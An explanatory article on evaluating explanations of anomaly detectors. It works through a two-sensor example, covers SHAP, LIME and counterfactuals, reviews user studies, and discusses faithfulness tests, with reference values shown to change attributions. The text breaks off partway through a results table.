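# Evaluating explanations of anomaly detection: what makes them useful to end users and developers

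## Anomaly detectors, their explanations, and the people who use them

Anomaly detection means finding the cases in a dataset that do not fit its normal pattern. Banks use it to catch stolen cards, manufacturers to catch damaged parts, and astronomers to find uncatalogued objects. An anomaly detector gives each case an anomaly score, which measures how far the case departs from normal data. The score alone gives little help to the person who has to deal with the case, so researchers have built explainers. These methods take a detector and a flagged case and produce a reason for the flag, such as a list of the inputs that raised the score most. Explanations need to be evaluated separately from the detector, because a good detector can come with a misleading explanation, and even an accurate explanation may not help its reader decide what to do.

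### From data to score to alert

Most detectors are unsupervised, meaning that developers fit them to data without labels. Labelled anomalies often do not exist, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out, and the few that do exist rarely cover all the ways in which a case can be odd. So developers model what is normal and treat departures from it as suspicious. In the formal version, a probability density $p^+$ describes normal behaviour, and the anomalies are the cases where that density is at or below some threshold $\tau$:

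$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

Nobody knows $p^+$ in most applications. In practice, a detector computes a score that rises as cases become less normal, and somebody picks a cut-off. Cases that score above it raise an alert.

The cut-off will always cause some false alarms, which are alerts on cases that turn out to be harmless or of no interest. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle, so a detector that flags everything outside that range will flag roughly 500 of every 10,000 normal readings. Moving the cut-off outwards reduces that number but makes the detector miss more real anomalies.

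Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the anomaly score. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) sorts the common ones into three families.

A density-based detector fits a probability model $p_\theta$ to normal data and scores a case by how improbable the model makes it:

$$o(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

In kernel density estimation, the usual example, this is a soft minimum of the squared distances from the case to the training examples. A case therefore scores low if it is close to a few of them and high if it is far from all of them.

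A reconstruction-based detector compresses each case and then rebuilds it. Because developers fit it to rebuild normal data well, a bad copy is a sign of something unusual. With $r(x)$ for the rebuilt case, the score is the squared difference:

$$o(x) = \|r(x) - x\|^2$$

Autoencoders and principal component analysis both work this way. Autoencoders are neural networks that pass data through a narrow middle layer, and principal component analysis is an older, simpler method.

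A boundary-based detector draws an envelope around the normal cases. In the deep one-class version, a neural network $\phi$ turns each case into a list of features, and developers train it to keep normal cases near the origin of that feature space. The score is the squared distance from the origin:

$$o(x) = \|\phi(x)\|^2$$

### Two sensors and one alert

A very small reconstruction detector is enough to show most of the difficulties with explanations. Two temperature sensors, A and B, hang in the same room and normally agree. The detector replaces both readings with their average and adds up the squared differences. If the sensors agree, the score is 0. A reading of (4, 0) becomes (2, 2), and the score is

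$$(4-2)^2 + (0-2)^2 = 8$$

The score simplifies to half the squared difference between the readings, $(a-b)^2/2$. With a cut-off of 2, the detector raises an alert whenever the readings differ by more than 2 degrees.

The score doesn't show which sensor is faulty, or whether either one is. Sunlight on A or a draught on B would produce the same alert. The readings (0, 4) and (24, 20) also score 8. The readings (40, 40) score 0, although a room at 40 degrees may well need attention.

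### An oddity need not be a fault

Whether an anomaly matters depends on context outside the data. *Anomaly Explanation* (Yepmo, 2022) gives the example of a temperature of 35 degrees Celsius, which a detector may flag as excessive even though it is normal in France in summer. With the explanation "the temperature is too high", a user who knows the season and place can dismiss the alert at once. Without it, the user has to search the record to find out what was odd.

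The definition of an anomaly can differ between the user, the detector and the explainer. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2022) gives the example of credit card fraud. The bank wants to find people who obtain money or goods by unethical means. Its detector may capture only unusually large payments and payments from places where the card has never been used. The explainer may then report that a payment was anomalous because it happened at midnight. This explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to a person, but it is not faithful, because it does not reflect what the detector computed.

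In astronomy, the proportion of alerts worth having can be low. *SNAD* (Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that searches sky surveys for unusual objects. In one of its analyses, the light curves (records of an object's brightness over time) of 68% of the outliers were bogus. In a later search for supernovae, the team ran a detector that adjusts to expert feedback over about 26.5 million light curves, inspected 2,100 outliers by eye and found 104 objects that looked like supernovae, or about one in twenty. Whether an alert is worth having also depends on who is looking. A supernova specialist may pass over an odd feature in the light curve of a Cepheid, a type of pulsating star, that a Cepheid specialist would recognise immediately.

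Biomedical data present a similar problem. Ruff and colleagues note that healthy people often differ from one another as much as they differ from patients. More generally, *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) describes analysts working down a ranked list in which a large fraction of the top entries are of no interest to them. The analyst is therefore part of the detection system. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) defines an anomaly as detected only when an analyst is shown the case and finds enough evidence that it is anomalous. If the record has hundreds of features and nothing to guide the analyst through them, the analyst can miss an anomaly that the detector ranked correctly.

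### What an explanation can look like

Here are four ways to explain the alert on (4, 0).

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Sensor A: 4. Sensor B: 4. |
| Rule | The sensors differ by more than 2 degrees. |
| Counterfactual | It would be normal if sensor A had read 0. |
| Sentence | The two sensors usually agree, but A now reads 4 degrees above B. |

A feature attribution divides the anomaly score among the inputs. The simplest way to get one from a reconstruction detector is to take each input's squared error, which here is 4 for each sensor. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, warns that a large error on one feature may stem from another. If the room really is at 0 degrees and A is broken, sensor B still receives half the anomaly score even though it works perfectly. In one test on a table of car specifications,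 Takeishi falsified a car's weight, and the largest error appeared under engine size.

The rule also covers other cases, so a technician can apply it to tomorrow's readings without running the detector. It doesn't show how far past the limit the readings were.

A counterfactual describes a changed version of the case that the detector would score as normal. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a changed case that has a score near zero and differs from the original as little as possible. For the two sensors, more than one counterfactual fits this definition. Lowering A to 0, raising B to 4 and moving both to 2 each take a total change of 4 degrees and bring the score to 0, but a technician would respond to each quite differently.

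Explanations written as sentences are the easiest to read, but also the easiest to add unsupported claims to. For example, "Sensor A is faulty" would follow naturally after the sentence in the table, but the detector did not compute whether the sensor was faulty.

Yepmo classifies explanations differently, by whether they use feature importance, feature values, comparison with a typical case, or comparison with the groups in the data. If a scooter appears in a collection of cars and bicycles, for example, an explanation of the last kind would be that it has an engine like a car and two wheels like a bicycle, but cars have four wheels and bicycles have no engine. A feature-importance ranking with "engine" and "wheels" at the top would be correct but would leave out most of this comparison.

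### How LIME and SHAP work

Two general-purpose explainers appear throughout this literature. Both can treat the detector as a black box, using only the inputs they feed it and the scores it returns.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The idea is that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and collects the model's output on each. It gives more weight to copies that are close to the original. Then it fits a simple model, usually a linear one with a handful of terms, to those outputs. In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

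$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the model under explanation, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its simplified description (which words are present, say) and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original case $x$. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

With numerical readings, the altered copies can be made by adding small random changes to the original values. Around (4, 0), the fitted line has a slope of about +4 for sensor A and about −4 for sensor B. Raising A by a tenth of a degree adds roughly 0.4 to the score, and raising B by a tenth lowers it by about the same amount. These slopes are rates of change near the case, not each sensor's share of the score of 8.

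Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways LIME can fail. If the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear approximation will fit it well. The simplified description of the input can also leave out what matters. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches can't convey.

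*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on the game theory problem of how to split a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. In its simplest form, it first sets every input to a reference value, a "normal" value that replaces the real one. It then restores the real values one at a time and credits each input with the resulting change in the output.

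The reference for the two sensors is (2, 2), where the score is 0. Restoring A first gives (4, 2), which scores 2, so A gets 2. Restoring B then gives (4, 0), which scores 8, so B gets the remaining 6. In the opposite order, B gets 2 and A gets 6. Since the order is arbitrary, SHAP averages over all orders, and each sensor gets 4. A different reference could have led to a different split of the same 8.

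In general the attributions $\phi_i$ and the starting value $\phi_0$ add up to the output:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive way of dividing a model's output among its inputs meets three conditions. The parts must add up to the output. An absent input must get nothing. If the model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs do, that input's share must not shrink. This is a strong mathematical result, but it doesn't establish whether the division helps anybody.

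Trying every combination of inputs is also impractical, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. Twenty inputs already make more than a million, so implementations use samples and shortcuts. The full definition averages the model's output over likely values of the missing inputs, given the ones already in place. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent. Takeishi argues that this assumption suits anomaly detection poorly, because a reconstruction detector works only when the inputs depend on one another. For example, if two sensors normally agree, filling in one reading without regard to the other produces pairs that hardly ever occur.

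### Explanations of images

The usual explanation for an image is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows how much each region contributed to the anomaly score. An explainer can make one by using the reconstruction error at each pixel, tracing the score back through the network, or masking parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. The heatmap is a feature attribution in which the features are pixels. It can reveal the Clever Hans effect, where a model produces correct outputs but relies on irrelevant inputs.

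A heatmap shows where an anomaly is, but some anomalies have no particular location. Liznerski and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. The normal data consist of red digits of any kind and the digit one in any colour, and the anomaly is a green seven. The heatmap highlights the horizontal bar that distinguishes a seven from a one, but it doesn't show that the colour also matters. Their counterfactual method produces two altered images, one with the bar erased and one with the seven turned red, which show both ways the digit could have been normal.

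However, a second neural network generates the altered pictures, and it is trained to make them realistic, with low anomaly scores and few changes. With one of the tested detectors, this network sometimes changed both the digit and the colour when changing either would have been enough. An odd counterfactual may therefore be due to the second network as much as to the detector.

### End users and developers

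End users read an explanation because they must act on the alert, for example by repairing a machine, blocking a card, or dismissing the case, while developers read it to improve the detector.

Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, write about the first of these people, a technician who looks after thousands of networked devices. In their account, the technician diagnoses the fault from the symptoms given in the explanation. In one case, an office ventilation unit's temperature sensor failed intermittently. The data showed airflow well above its target, a hot-water valve around 100% open and a room colder than it should have been. Tracing these symptoms to the sensor takes knowledge of ventilation units, which the detector lacks. Sipple and Youssef also describe a "model-oriented" expert, who trains, validates and deploys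 the model but doesn't work on the monitored system.

Operators and developers ask different questions about the same alert. In *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the operator of a system that looks for anomalies in aerial images asks why the behaviour deviates from normal patterns, while the developer asks how the model came to treat it as an anomaly. Operators also need a way to disagree with the system. According to *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a useful explanation in factory inspection lets the operator check the prediction independently and catch both false alarms and missed defects.

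Developers tend to work on many cases at once. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a bank's fraud model, which is a classifier rather than an anomaly detector in the strict sense. Its precision is 0.71, so 29 of every 100 flagged payments are false alarms. Fraud analysts and customer service agents deal with flagged payments as they come in. The data scientists look for clusters of false alarms, for example in one merchant category or location, because a cluster suggests a fault they can fix. Compliance officers want a record that lets them reconstruct a decision later. Ribeiro and colleagues make a related distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it.

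The technician wants to know which of the two sensors to replace, but cannot tell from any of the four explanations above. The developer may get more from the rule. It includes only the gap between the readings, which shows that the detector will not raise an alert when both sensors rise to 40 together.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of explanations into three levels, according to how closely they resemble real use.

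Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher computes a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. For the sensors, the researcher could check that the attributions add up to 8. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such tests once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation, when a method is too immature for human trials, or when a trial would be unethical. The tests are inexpensive, but it is hard to know whether the stand-in reflects anything users care about.

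In human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. They may choose the better of two explanations, say what change to the input would change the output, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. For example, a volunteer who has read the rule for the sensors should be able to work out that (7, 4) will raise an alert with a score of 4.5. Volunteers don't need to know anything about heating systems, which makes them easy to recruit but limits what the results can establish about technicians.

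Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users on their real task. For example, maintenance technicians might use explanations to decide which sensor to replace, while the researcher counts correct repairs. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened or partial version of the task, provided that domain experts carry it out. They also ask for a comparison with how well people do when given explanations written by other people, which is a demanding standard. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to carry out because experts' time is scarce.

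A method that does well at one level may not do well at the next. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the links between the levels as open problems. They suggest building a large table, with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, to find out which low-effort measures predict success in use. Filling each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

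## Deciding what the explanation must help someone do

"The explanation is useful" is too vague a claim to test. *PROVEX* (2025), for example, describes an explainer for a detector that looks for attacks in the activity of a computer's programs, files and network connections. For one attack, the explainer picked out a web server that had started a command shell, which then read a sensitive file. The paper's evidence that this is helpful is feedback from peers and its authors' own analysis. The explanation does look sensible, but the case study didn't compare analysts who had it with analysts who didn't, so it couldn't have shown that the explanation was unhelpful.

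One testable claim is that technicians who see the feature attribution replace the right sensor more often than technicians who see only the alert. This claim specifies a user, a decision, a measure of success and a comparison group. It would probably be false for the two sensors that read (4, 0), because the method attributes the anomaly equally to both.

The table does the same for three common purposes.

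| Purpose | User | Decision | Measure of success | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fault | Technician or developer | Which part of the machine, or of the detector, to repair | Share of faults correctly located, and time taken | Similar people who see the alert and the data but no explanation |
| Trusting an output when trust is warranted | Analyst | Whether to act on an alert or dismiss it | Share of real anomalies acted on, and share of false alarms dismissed | Analysts who see the same alerts with only the score, or with a placebo explanation |
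| Noticing that the detector has not learned its task | Developer or reviewer | Whether to deploy the detector | Share of flawed detectors rejected, and share of sound ones accepted | Reviewers who see only the detector's test results |

A placebo explanation is a random or irrelevant explanation used as a control. People may work more carefully, or trust the detector more, just because they were given something to read. Researchers can't separate that effect from the effect of the content if their only control group gets no explanation.

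Measuring trust takes two counts, the real alerts analysts act on and the false alarms they act on, because an explanation can improve one while worsening the other. If 8 of 20 alerts are real, analysts who are persuaded by an explanation to act on every alert will catch all 8 but also chase 12 false alarms. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) argues that designers of security tools should aim for appropriate trust, and that explanations should make analysts sceptical when the case calls for it.

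The same applies to reviewers of whole detectors. A reviewer who rejects every detector will catch all the flawed ones, so a trial has to include sound detectors too.

### From attribution to diagnosis

Sipple and Youssef offer a way to see why a correct explanation can help a developer and fail an analyst. They separate extracting an explanation from the detector, which is a job for an algorithm, from combining it with expert knowledge to reach a diagnosis, which is a job for a person. They write the two steps as functions:

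$$B:\mathbb{R}^D \to [0,1]^D \qquad\qquad I:[0,1]^D \to \mathcal{P}(C)$$

The explainer $B$ takes a case with $D$ readings and returns a share of blame for each reading. The expert's interpretation $I$ takes those shares and returns a set of possible diagnoses from $C$, the list of conditions the expert knows about. $\mathcal{P}(C)$ is the collection of all sets that can be drawn from $C$.

Since $C$ depends on the reader, the same attribution can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an explainer attributes a heating alert mostly to the outdoor temperature. A developer may remember that all the training data came from summer, and add winter data. A technician's list contains stuck valves and broken pumps, but the attribution doesn't point to any of them, so the technician still doesn't know whether to visit the building.

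Sipple and Youssef's experiments test only the first step. They compare attributions with the readings that technicians had marked as relevant to each fault, which doesn't show whether a technician could identify the fault from the attributions.

The form of an explanation can also suit some readers better than others. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) tested a tool that explains anomalies in computer logs, partly through reports on the detector's attention weights (numbers in a language model that control how much each piece of text draws on the others). Many of the 13 users found these reports too technical or too poorly explained for people outside machine learning, although most of the 13 were technically proficient. The tool's suggested actions were among the features users valued most.

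Sometimes an explanation lacks the information an analyst needs. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) covers detectors that monitor changing networks of interactions. An analyst wants to know whether an alert came from a suspicious counterparty or from a suspicious pattern in the history of interactions. A single list of scores for the network's connections can't distinguish between these two causes, though it may be enough for a developer who wants to know which connections influenced the detector.

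Experienced analysts know many more possible diagnoses than newcomers, so results from one group may not hold for the other. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested help with intrusion alerts on 13 participants, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system.

### What security practitioners ask for

Asking the people who deal with alerts is one way to find out what an explanation should contain. For *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations, with 2 to 23 years of experience. Most worked in or with security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. The interviews were about the reports these teams write on alerts, not the output of explainers. Most of the organisations had no written criteria for a good report, but the veterans judged reports in similar ways. The researchers derived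 eleven criteria from 337 comments.

| What the report is for | What practitioners look for |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to do | A clear conclusion about whether the alert is real and how urgent it is; specific next actions in order of priority; the effect on the business; wording and detail that suit the reader |
| Understanding what happened | Accurate facts, with assumptions and limits stated; the role of the affected equipment; the meaning of log entries as well as the entries themselves; comparisons with the past and with other logs |
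| Accounting for the analysis | A clear structure; a traceable path from evidence to conclusion; a statement of what the analyst covered and who is responsible for the rest |

A feature attribution meets few of these criteria. It can contribute evidence, but the detector usually has no information about the business impact or the equipment's role. One participant said that a machine's role can completely change the priority and meaning of an alert. Another complained that reports often list the addresses that communicated and leave the reader to find out what those systems are for, a complaint that could also apply to a list of feature names and numbers.

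The interviews don't show that a report with these qualities leads to better decisions, but some of the criteria are easy to test. One participant wanted the reasoning to be clear enough that "a third party could reproduce" it. To test this, a researcher could give the evidence and the explanation to a second analyst and count how often that analyst reaches the same conclusion. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the deployment of an AI assistant in a security operations centre. One analyst there would similarly need to see how the assistant reached its conclusion in order to trust the assistant more.

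Scoring reports against such criteria is partly subjective. Okada and colleagues turned their criteria into a checklist, which a practitioner and one of the researchers applied separately to ten real reports. The two agreed on whether a report met an item for just over 60% of the items.

### A ranking of six formats

In *PARs*, which proposes "predicate-based association rules" as an explanation format, Feng (2023) asked 30 people to rank six formats by usefulness. They all regularly used anomaly detection systems at work, for example to predict equipment failures or detect network intrusions. They saw one alert from a water tank, where the level was 11.1, the pump was on, the valve was closed and the temperature was 25.

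| Format | Explanation of the alert | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | If the level is above 10 and the pump is on, the valve should be open. | 1.4 |
| Anchor | If the level is above 10, the pump is on and the valve is closed, the case is an anomaly. | 2.3 |
| LIME | Level above 10, pump on and valve closed raise the probability of an anomaly (0.3, 0.2, 0.4); temperature below 30 lowers it (0.1). | 3.8 |
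| SHAP | Level, pump and valve raise the probability (0.3, 0.2, 0.4); temperature lowers it (0.1). | 4.1 |
| COIN | Level 0.3, pump 0.2, valve 0.4, temperature 0.1. | 4.1 |
| SOAM | Level, pump and valve are abnormal. | 5.3 |

Of the 30 users, 24 ranked the PAR first. They found rules easier to understand and liked getting concrete information about the suspect feature. The PAR singles out the valve and gives the position it should have been in. The Anchor rule includes the same three readings without indicating which one is wrong.

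However, Feng had the users rank the formats on the assumption that every explanation was accurate, and real explanations often aren't. In a separate test, Feng altered one to three features in normal records and checked whether each explainer could find them. With as many guesses as there were altered features, the PARs found 66% of them on average, SHAP 59% and LIME 39%. Someone reading an instruction as definite as "the valve should be open" gets no hint that it might be wrong, and the ranking doesn't measure how people would cope with such errors.

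Another reason not to treat the PAR as the best format for everyone is that Feng derives the rules from the training data, not from the detector. The method looks for patterns that hold in more than 90% of the cases they apply to, and explains an alert with the patterns that the case breaks. Two different detectors that flagged the same case would get the same PARs. That may be fine for a technician who wants to know what is odd about the tank, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether the detector has learned its task.

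### Satisfaction and performance

Ranking explanation formats is different from using them, just as rating an explanation is different from learning from it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested the connection with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. The study did not involve an anomaly detector, but it included a placebo group, which most studies of explanations lack.

Online workers practised on up to ten chess puzzles involving two tactics, forks and pins. When they made a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they could have inferred from the recommendation. The third group got the recommendation with an "actionable" explanation that contained new information, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".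 The researchers wrote all the explanations. Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles without help.

The score for a puzzle was

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

| Group | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

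The placebo group had the highest average during practice and the lowest on the test. The actionable group did significantly better on the test than the placebo group (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than the group with no explanation. These results cover 208 test attempts by 70 people. The researchers excluded 163 other attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed many of the worst performances, but a similar share of attempts from each group.

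Afterwards, 96 participants rated their satisfaction with the practice and with the agent, as well as the agent's explanatory power. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21). A survey alone would therefore have missed the difference in what people learned.

This doesn't prove that people liked the explanations equally. With about 32 people in each group, a comparison between two groups has only an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The researchers had also expected placebo explanations to be more satisfying than no explanation, but the ratings didn't show this.

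A larger experiment gave similar results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) asked 189 people to choose the most profitable ages at which to claim US Social Security benefits. Participants rated placebo and actionable explanations as equally satisfying, but the actionable group did better than the placebo group on an unaided test (p = 0.0025 for the average error).

People given actionable explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than people given no explanation (p = 0.036), but their average error was not significantly lower (p = 0.073). The bonus for each choice fell by a quarter of its full value for every year of error and reached zero at four years, so an error of ten years lost no more of the bonus than an error of four. A researcher who picked the measure after seeing the results could report either conclusion, which is a good reason to choose it in advance.

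Ratings can also favour explanations that mislead people more often. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a study in which 32 people looked at product photographs with a detector's verdict and an explanation, then judged whether the verdict was correct and whether the explanation helped. Participants rated explanations from a system called Anomaly-OV as helpful in 59.2% of responses, compared with 55.6% for the paper's own system. The researchers also counted an explanation as misleading when a participant found it at least partly helpful but misjudged the verdict. The rate of misleading explanations was 11.7% for Anomaly-OV and 3.1% for the paper's system. This gap may be partly due to the detectors, since some verdicts may have been easier to judge than others regardless of the explanation.

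### A panel that measured only perception

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 professionals with relevant experience in areas such as virtual asset transactions, anomaly detection and compliance. Each reviewed two suspicious cryptocurrency cases. For each case, they rated a summary of the transaction's features and a written rationale that added expert knowledge and context, using five-point scales for qualities such as trust, usefulness and clarity.

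The written rationale got significantly higher ratings, and Na and colleagues conclude that it gives investigators what they need to work with an AI system. But the panel made no decisions that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. Both cases were anomalies, so we can't tell from the ratings whether an equally fluent rationale would have persuaded the panel to pursue a harmless transaction. In one trial, explanations made fraud analysts more confident without improving their decisions. The two explanations the panel rated also differed in both content and style, so it's hard to know which difference affected the ratings.

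The statistics are also weaker than Na and colleagues suggest in the text. They report p-values below 0.001 for every quality, but their table includes several larger ones and omits one of the seven qualities, the intention to adopt the system. For trust in the second case, the table lists a t-value of 2.298 with a p-value below 0.001, but with 24 participants, that t-value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

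The same 24 people could have provided much stronger evidence. The researchers could have mixed real anomalies with false alarms, given each participant one kind of explanation per case, and asked which cases to escalate and which to clear. The rationale would then have counted as useful only if it improved those decisions.

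## Checking that an explanation reflects the detector

If an explainer attributes a fraud alert mainly to the time of the payment, and the analyst finds this odd, the analyst can't tell from the explanation alone whether the explainer has misrepresented the detector or the detector really does rely on the time. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that explanations that look right are ambiguous too. A heatmap that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird may come from a sound model and a faithful explainer, but an unfaithful explainer can also produce it for a flawed model.

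Asking people whether an explanation makes sense measures its plausibility. To measure faithfulness, a researcher has to experiment on the detector or know in advance what it must have used. DFKI, the German research centre that publishes an online catalogue of evaluation methods, makes the same distinction when explanations are compared with reference answers. The comparison measures faithfulness if the process that generated the data allows only one reason for the output, but it measures plausibility if people marked the relevant inputs, because the detector may have used other inputs.

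Some studies do not separate whether an explanation reflects the detector from whether it matches expert knowledge. *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, by Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, defines faithfulness as agreement with both the model's decision and expert knowledge. An explanation cannot agree with both when the detector relies on the wrong inputs.

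### How the reference value changes the attribution

A detector can also have more than one faithful explanation. For the two temperature sensors that read (4, 0), both the squared errors and SHAP with the reference (2, 2) divide the score of 8 equally between the sensors. But every pair of equal readings scores 0, so (0, 0) and (4, 4) are just as normal as (2, 2).

With the reference (0, 0), restoring sensor A's real reading gives (4, 0), which scores 8. Restoring B's reading then changes nothing, because B's real reading is 0. In the opposite order, restoring B changes nothing and restoring A adds 8. SHAP therefore attributes all 8 to sensor A.

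With the reference (4, 4), restoring A changes nothing and restoring B adds 8, in either order, so SHAP now attributes all 8 to sensor B.

In symbols, let $s_A$ be the score with only A restored, $s_B$ the score with only B restored, and $s_{AB}$ the score with both restored. Since the reference scores 0, the average over the two orders is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s_A + (s_{AB} - s_B)\big] \qquad\qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s_B + (s_{AB} - s_A)\big]$$

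| Reference | $s_A$ | $s_B$ | $s_{AB}$ | Sensor A's share | Sensor B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (20, 20) | 128 | 200 | 8 | −32 | 40 |

For any reference $(r, r)$, the shares are $8 - 2r$ for A and $2r$ for B. The last row uses an ordinary room temperature as the reference, which many people would consider the natural choice. On a chart of those attributions, sensor A would seem to have made the case less anomalous.

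In every row, the SHAP values add up to 8 and correctly explain how the score rises from 0 at a particular pair of equal readings to 8 at (4, 0). The detector computes only how far the sensors disagree, so it can't show which one is broken. That takes outside knowledge, such as a reading from a third thermometer or a maintenance record. If the technician knows that the room is at 0 degrees, (0, 0) is a sensible reference, and SHAP will correctly single out sensor A because the technician supplied the true temperature.

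### Replacing the highlighted inputs

The most common test of faithfulness is to replace the inputs that the explanation ranks highest with normal values, then run the detector again. If those inputs produced the high score, the score should fall. The researcher should also replace the same number of randomly chosen inputs to check whether the explanation does better than chance.

This test needs replacement values, so it has the same problem as SHAP. Replacing sensor A's reading with 0 lowers the score from 8 to 0, replacing it with 4 leaves the score at 8, and replacing it with 20 gives (20, 0), which scores 200.

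Jakubowski and colleagues used a version that takes the sizes of the attributions into account. It replaces many different groups of inputs and checks whether groups with larger attributions produce larger falls in the score:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g_i,\; f(x) - f(x_S)\Big)$$

Here $g_i$ is the attribution of input $i$, $S$ is a group of inputs, and $x_S$ is the case with that group replaced. The best possible correlation is 1.

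For the two sensors, the possible groups are A alone, B alone and both together. These are the correlations for three of the attributions above:

| Attribution (A, B) | Test replaces readings with 0 | With 2 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (4, 4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 8) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each attribution scores perfectly when the test uses the same reference as the explainer, and worse otherwise. A low correlation can therefore result from mismatched references rather than from the explainer misrepresenting the detector.

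Jakubowski and colleagues applied this test to a simulation of cold rolling, in which a series of rollers presses steel strip thinner. They generated 20,000 samples, about 3% of them anomalous, with 42 variables each, and trained eight detectors. They compared SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals on each detector, replacing 20 variables at a time in 100 different ways. SHAP had the highest correlation for all eight detectors. LIME did reasonably well on those built from decision trees but poorly on autoencoders.

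This test favors SHAP, which also replaces groups of inputs with background values and measures the change in score. To include counterfactuals, the researchers treated the change in each variable as its attribution. This puts counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because a change in roller speed, for example, isn't a share of the anomaly score.

The test also doesn't measure whether the detector is any good. SHAP beat the other explainers even on Half-Space Trees, a detector for which only 4% of alerts were real anomalies.

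### When random replacement does better

He, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* that random choices can beat an explainer on this test. In one example, a model for detecting security flaws classified a piece of program code as vulnerable with 100% confidence. Deleting the 20% of words that an explainer ranked highest cut that confidence to about 28%, while deleting a random 20% cut it to about 12%.

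They suggest this happens because a damaged input no longer resembles anything the model saw in training, so the model's output may change for reasons unrelated to the deleted features. They checked this on a collection of small photographs, using a separate method to flag images that looked unlike the training data. The method flagged about 10% of the original photographs, 64% of those with the highlighted pixels removed, and almost all of those with everything except the highlighted pixels made black.

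He and colleagues concluded that the replacement test doesn't suit anomaly detection. In their security tasks, random deletions often made malicious cases look normal, while setting features to zero didn't make normal cases look malicious. However, their models were classifiers trained on labelled examples. With an unsupervised detector, altering features in these ways can instead make a case look more anomalous, because the score measures how far the case departs from normal data.

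Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) obtained results of both kinds in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*. Their method finds the features that an autoencoder reconstructs worst, then uses SHAP to show which other inputs led to each poor reconstruction. They tested it on credit card payments and network connections by replacing the highlighted features with either their average in the data or the autoencoder's reconstructed values. The table gives the average anomaly score of 400 anomalies.

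| Features replaced | Cards, average values | Cards, rebuilt values | Network, average values | Network, rebuilt values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
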